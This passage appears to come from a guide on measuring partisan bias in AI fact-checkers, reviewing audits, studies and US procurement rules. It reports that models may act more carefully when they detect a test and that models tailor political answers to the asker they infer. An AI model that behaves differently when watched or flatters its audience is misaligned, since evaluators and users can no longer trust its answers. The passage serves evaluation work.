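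The test can also fail on famous quotations. If it attributes a line from a presidential speech to someone else, a model that recognises the line may answer "false" because of the wrong attribution, even if the claim is true. Similarly, in Loi's audit, a model lowered an argument's rating partly because the named foundation seemed unlikely to have made it. The evaluator should leave out any claim whose real speaker the model can name, and should ask whether the claim itself ("unemployment fell") is true, not whether the whole sentence ("Senator Smith said that unemployment fell") is true.

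A model may also respond more carefully than it would in ordinary use if it detects that it is being tested, and a bare prompt with a claim and a party label looks like a bias test. In eight of the 26 conversations in Loi's audit, the ratings didn't change. Two of those ended with a statement from the model that an argument's source shouldn't affect its strength, but the logs don't show whether it had detected the test.

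Khan and colleagues found that the outlets a model ranked highest when asked directly were often not the ones it favoured when choosing between stories. The test should therefore resemble the real task as closely as possible. For a model that checks social media posts, the party could appear in a profile beside a city, a job and a follower count, as it did in AlDahoul and Zaki's study. Each version of the claim could be mixed in among ordinary requests.

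## What audits of language models show and what they leave open

Requests from ordinary users produce far more verdicts than any swap test, but researchers don't control which claims users submit. *@Grok Is This True?* collected 1,671,841 English-language requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This finding is a count of the chatbots' own verdicts, so errors in an evaluator's truth labels can't have produced it. The other three explanations remain open: the Republican posts may have been less accurate, users may have picked them differently, or both chatbots may be harder on Republicans.

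### What agreement between chatbots proves

Different companies own Grok and Perplexity, so a gap that appears in both is unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's training. International Finance, reporting on a test in which five chatbots checked Donald Trump's most repeated claims, quotes a stronger view, that the models are "completely independent". If they were, their agreement would be a check of reliability between raters.

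Developers train the models on much of the same internet text, so the models' errors aren't independent. Like fact-checkers who trust the same sources, they can all repeat the same falsehood. A list of Trump's known falsehoods is also a weak test, because a model that calls every statement false will get a perfect score.

Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Two chatbots can disagree this much about individual posts and still find the same gap between parties. An evaluator could learn more from how much their verdicts overlap within each party. Suppose each chatbot rates 30 of 100 Republican posts inaccurate. If they picked those posts independently, about 9 would be on both lists. An overlap of 25 would mean that both chatbots are responding to something in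 the particular posts. An overlap near 9 would mean that they share only the rate, which is what a general bias against the party would produce.

The users' choice of posts is a bigger problem. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* treats many requests under a post as a sign that it may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about Republicans' posts, so the gap probably doesn't come only from Democrats targeting their opponents. But if Republican falsehoods spread further, users may ask about a larger share of them than of Democratic ones. Two chatbots that made no errors would then agree on every post and still rate a larger share of the Republican posts inaccurate, even if the parties were equally accurate overall, because both chatbots would see the same selected posts.

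The study also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so the chatbots were somewhat less reliable than people. But overall agreement doesn't show whether errors hurt one party more than the other, and 100 posts would be too few to measure that. With 25 true posts from each party and a false positive rate of about 20%, the margin of error on the difference between the parties' rates would be about 22 percentage points.

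The researchers also queried versions of Grok directly, outside X. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. A buyer should therefore test the product it will use. Breaking news may be the hardest case. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found Grok's verifications inaccurate and conflicting.

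### Three cases of unequal treatment

Some experiments rule out more of the explanations because the researchers controlled the claims. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary article about a claim, searches for evidence that resembles the article, and then gives a verdict. They asked the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write two articles about each of 500 claims, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. The model refused to support 94, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to argue against only 2.

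Both conditions used the same 500 claims, so neither the choice of claims nor their labels can explain the difference between 94 and 2 refusals. The model treats arguing for a claim differently from arguing against it. The refusal counts aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether the model also treats the parties differently. If they were broken down, a model that refuses to defend falsehoods would show more refusals for whichever party makes more of them.

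The refusals also had little effect on verdicts. When any two of the prompts were compared, roughly half the evidence the system found with each was unique to that prompt. Yet asking for supportive articles lowered the share of claims judged false by only four percentage points, and the other prompts changed it by less than one. An evaluator who tested only whether the model would argue both sides could reject a system whose verdicts barely depend on its willingness to do so.

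*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, a German study of loaded questions, rules out more explanations. Before the 2024 European election, German parties gave their positions on 38 statements for the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool. The researchers reversed the positions of four parties to create false claims, then wrote questions that assumed those claims were true, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro. The parties' own answers determined what counted as true, every party faced the same statements, and all the claims were false. Any difference in a model's responses between parties would therefore come from how it treats them or what it knows about each.

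To measure knowledge, the researchers also asked direct questions about each position six times. GPT-4o tended to reject false claims about the far-right AfD even when its direct answers showed weak knowledge. It rejected the false claim all three times for a quarter of the AfD questions in this weak-knowledge group. So GPT-4o seems to treat the AfD differently, but it isn't clear that this harms the party. Rejecting these claims corrects a false account of what the AfD wants, so GPT-4o describes the party more accurately than it describes others.

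GPT-4o's treatment of the AfD would look worse if it also rejected true statements about the party more often. The researchers collected answers to questions built on true statements but didn't analyse them. Without that analysis, it is unclear whether the model is better at spotting falsehoods about the AfD or more likely to object when the party is mentioned. The researchers suggest that the model may be reproducing people's habit of challenging statements on controversial subjects.

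In a third study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) created the unequal treatment themselves by building two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Across two experiments with 705 Americans, the chatbots checked 132 headlines that were balanced between true and false and by which party the headline favoured.

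| Chatbot | True headlines labelled correctly | False headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 88–91% | 90–91% |
| Right-leaning | 80–86% | 85–91% |

The chatbots shared an underlying model, a set of headlines and an answer key, so the difference comes from how the researchers configured them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the right-leaning outlets from that of the instructions to reflect a liberal or conservative outlook. The result also depends on the answer key, which took its true headlines from Reuters, the Associated Press and fact-checkers, and its false ones from fact-checkers. If those organisations err against the right, the right-leaning chatbot was more accurate than the table suggests.

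When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

Better sources can also make a model look fairer than it is. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles improved their accuracy by 233% on average. If the models' answers are also graded against PolitiFact's ratings, a model can score well by copying those ratings, along with any slant they have.

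### Just Facts and its hundred questions

In 2026 Just Facts, a US research institute, put 100 multiple-choice questions to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each question was meant to draw out a falsehood from one political side, according to Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). One question was whether the US spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has claimed. It ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020. Another was whether government funding per college student has fallen since 2000. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have claimed that it fell, but they left out federal money. With that included, funding per student rose by 31%.

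The percentage scores from Just Facts and the reported total of 74 wrong answers are consistent only if 33 of the questions were about the right's falsehoods and 67 were about the left's.

| Model | Correct on the right's falsehoods | Correct on the left's falsehoods | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31 of 33 (94%) | 50 of 67 (75%) | 19 |
| Gemini | 30 of 33 (91%) | 51 of 67 (76%) | 15 |
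| Claude | 30 of 33 (91%) | 54 of 67 (81%) | 10 |
| Grok | 24 of 33 (73%) | 56 of 67 (84%) | −11 |

On this list, a model that erred equally often on both kinds of question would repeat twice as many of the left's falsehoods as the right's. Comparing percentages corrects for this, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. Suppose an even-handed model gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, whichever side they target. If 80% of the questions about the right's falsehoods are easy, but only 40% of those about the left's, the model will score 90% on the right's and 80% on the left's. Claude's scores were almost the same. The difference between the two scores was statistically significant only for ChatGPT.

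Small changes in a question's wording can change which answer counts as false. One question asks what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day", and the correct answer is less than 1%. The figure would be higher for hunger at any time in the year. Another question asks whether the death rate in the main trials of two COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. It was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so Just Facts' answer is "about the same". Claude answered "vaccine", which could be defended on a literal reading of the question, but Just Facts counted it as a falsehood from the right.

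All four models answered the same questions, but Grok's difference ran the other way. ChatGPT's and Grok's differences are 30 points apart, with a margin of error of about 22 points. Neither the choice of questions nor the parties' real accuracy can easily explain that gap, so at least one of the two models probably leans. The test doesn't show where the neutral point is, just as comparing newspapers only with one another doesn't.

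If Grok's errors tend to favour the right, hostility to Republicans is unlikely to explain why it rated their posts on X inaccurate more often. This supports the other explanations only modestly, because the two studies tested different versions of Grok and its 11-point difference could be due to chance.

Error rates can change greatly with the questions asked. The four models that Just Facts tested gave wrong answers 18.5% of the time, and Grok did about as well as ChatGPT. Forum AI, a company, asked the same four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok the figure was nearly 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The rates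 may differ partly because a written answer contains many facts that could be wrong, while a multiple-choice answer contains one. Forum AI also found that biased answers from Grok mostly favoured the right and those from the other three favoured the left. Two tests that use different questions and find the same direction of bias are more persuasive than either alone.

### A left lean from training on truth

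An older study raised the possibility that training for truthfulness itself pushes models to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, worked with reward models, which give a piece of text a score. Developers use these scores to teach a language model which answers to prefer. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

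- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions
- FEVER, facts about people and things, taken from Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated

The researchers trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which gave 12 combinations. They had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to match in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements got a higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

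Fulay and colleagues first suspected political content in the training data. Using a keyword search followed by manual checking, they found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. They removed these examples before training the models, so overt political content in the data can't explain the result.

Style might also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", for example, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing them. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the pattern for the generated facts, so style may explain the lean there. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the full models.

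The lean also varied by topic. With each topic's effect added to the overall lean, the truth-trained models favoured left-leaning statements by 0.23 points of reward on labour unions, but right-leaning statements by 0.15 on the death penalty. They also slightly favoured right-leaning statements on taxation.

These checks make two kinds of flaw in the training data unlikely, but they don't rule out other causes. GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for the left. The Pythia models, which are tiny by current standards, had already been trained on a great deal of internet text and may have learned from it to associate left-leaning phrasing with reliable sources. The left-leaning statements may also have rested on better facts. Many of the statements express policy positions, which can't be true or false, so a preference for them doesn't show that a model would misjudge factual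 claims.

Later work hasn't found a single cause. In AlDahoul and Zaki's experiments, post-training shifted a model's doubts about each party, and the direction of the shift seemed to depend on the raw model. This result would be surprising if truthfulness training always pushed models left, although post-training teaches much more than truthfulness.

### Must an aligned model lean left?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest inevitably makes them lean left. In Hagendorff's view, the left places more emphasis on avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Honesty means following the best evidence, which contradicts positions such as climate-change denial that are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call the lean a problem are arguing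 against these standards.

Hagendorff's argument about honesty is partly right, since an honest model will flag more claims from whichever side makes more false ones. But honesty can't explain why a model would flag the right's true claims more often than the left's, or accept more of the left's false claims than the right's. Just Facts presents its test as a check on this argument. ChatGPT gave 17 wrong answers on the left's falsehoods and 2 on the right's, and if the answer key is correct, honesty doesn't explain any of these errors.

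Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues and suggests that truth-trained models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus. The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. The truth-trained models leaned left by only 0.07 points on climate change, less than a third of their lean on labour unions, where there is much less scientific consensus.

The argument about values has a different weakness. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative framework would add loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' current rules leave out. If so, the models' political lean comes from the values developers chose, and choosing others could change it. Whether they should is a fair question about how models discuss abortion or patriotism, but it has little bearing on factual questions, such as whether unemployment fell in a given state.

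### Why a political-lean score doesn't settle factual bias

Most published audits place a model's stated views on a left-right scale rather than measure its errors. Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and colleagues at Dartmouth and Stanford, for example, had 10,000 Americans judge whether chatbots' answers to political questions seemed slanted. According to Issues & Insights, Democrats, Republicans and independents all judged nearly every leading model to lean left.

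The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026. Its article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers even more often.

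These questions asked, for instance, whether the US should abolish the electoral college or adopt single-payer health care. No answer to them is true or false, so a lean score can't rule out any of the four explanations for a gap in flags. The 30-word limit may also affect the score, since it leaves a model little room to present a second side.

Models' lean on opinions in the Post's test was only loosely connected to their lean on facts in Just Facts' test. Gemini was the most balanced model on opinions, but its 15-point difference on facts was almost as large as ChatGPT's. Grok leaned left on opinions and right on facts. The differences on facts are uncertain, but a buyer who chose a fact-checking model by its lean on opinions could easily choose the wrong one.

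The choice of task can also change the score. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets, then compared the summaries with left- and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's were closest to the right, by a very small margin. When the same models classified articles as left, centre or right, all four tended to place articles about elections too far right, and three placed articles about race too far left.

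#### What the companies test

OpenAI told the Post that it tests for political bias and couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. It also said the Post's test didn't reflect how most people use its products, which seems a reasonable objection to a test of 30-word answers. But neither statement includes error rates for true and false claims that help each party, which a buyer of a fact-checking model would need.

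Equal treatment of viewpoints is a different goal. A company might test for it by asking its model to argue for and against a policy and comparing the quality of the two answers. On a factual claim, such as that 5G causes COVID-19, equally persuasive answers would be a fault. The Llama model that refused to defend 94 claims would do badly on such a test, though its refusals hardly changed the system's verdicts.

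#### The presumed auditor

A model's lean score may also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% when it described the asker as a progressive Democrat. On a finer measure of the distance between answers, the Republican description shifted answers to the right eight times as far as the Democratic one shifted them to the left.

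In a follow-up, the models usually described the unnamed asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time.

The models clearly adapt to the asker, but this may explain less of their usual left lean than those answers suggest. When the asker was described as an "ordinary American answering a survey", answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved right by 0.035 on the finer measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mostly from tailoring answers to a left-leaning academic, changing the asker to an ordinary American should have removed more of it. Models that already side with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions also have little room to move further left, which would make shifts to the left smaller than shifts to the right. And a model may treat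 "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction about what kind of answer to give.

The study covered opinions, and verdicts on facts may not shift as much with the asker. An evaluator can check by repeating a fact-checking test with different askers. Just Facts used new accounts to keep the models from tailoring their answers to its history, but a hundred careful multiple-choice questions about politics can still give a model clues about who wrote them.

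### What US agencies must ask for

Federal rules treat accuracy and political balance as parts of the same requirement. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, argues that ideologies built into AI models can distort their accuracy. The order says the government must not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). That wording rests on the assumption that removing ideology makes a model more truthful.

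The Office of Management and Budget's guidance of December 2025 sets out the two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** requires truthful answers to requests for facts or analysis. Models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality** requires nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not *intentionally* build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

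Neither principle requires equal flag rates. The neutrality principle is largely about what developers intend, so a model that flags one party more often because that party makes more false claims can satisfy both. A developer who secretly told a model to reflect conservative views, as in He and colleagues' experiment, or liberal views would violate the neutrality principle, and might also violate the truth-seeking principle if the model became less accurate.

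Neutrality and truth-seeking come into conflict when someone has to measure neutrality. The guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example of a vendor's bias test. A model can score well on such pairs by always presenting both sides, as Gemini did in the Post's test even when asked whether the US should conquer new territory for resources. This is at least neutral in form on a question of values, but on a settled question of fact it would break the truth-seeking rule, under which a model should express uncertainty only where the evidence is uncertain.

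The order also directs evaluators towards one kind of bias. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies, and says that in AI this includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information". An agency that tested only for such distortions could find errors that favour the left and miss those that favour the right. Just Facts' results for Grok suggest that tests should check for both kinds of error.

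Complaints create a similar problem. Agencies had until March 2026 to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Suppose staff use the even-handed model from the running example, which flags 240 of Party A's claims and 380 of Party B's. If one flag in ten prompts a complaint, the agency will receive 24 complaints of unfairness to Party A and 38 of unfairness to Party B, even though the model has the same error rates for both.

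Those complaints could affect a contract, because the guidance tells agencies to make the main requirements conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Under this pressure, a vendor might raise the threshold for Party B until the model flags 240 claims from each party. The model would be no worse at telling true claims from false ones, but it would miss about 175 of Party B's false claims (44%) instead of 80 (20%). An agency can prevent this by stating in the contract that it will judge neutrality by error rates on labelled claims from each party, not by the number of flags or complaints.
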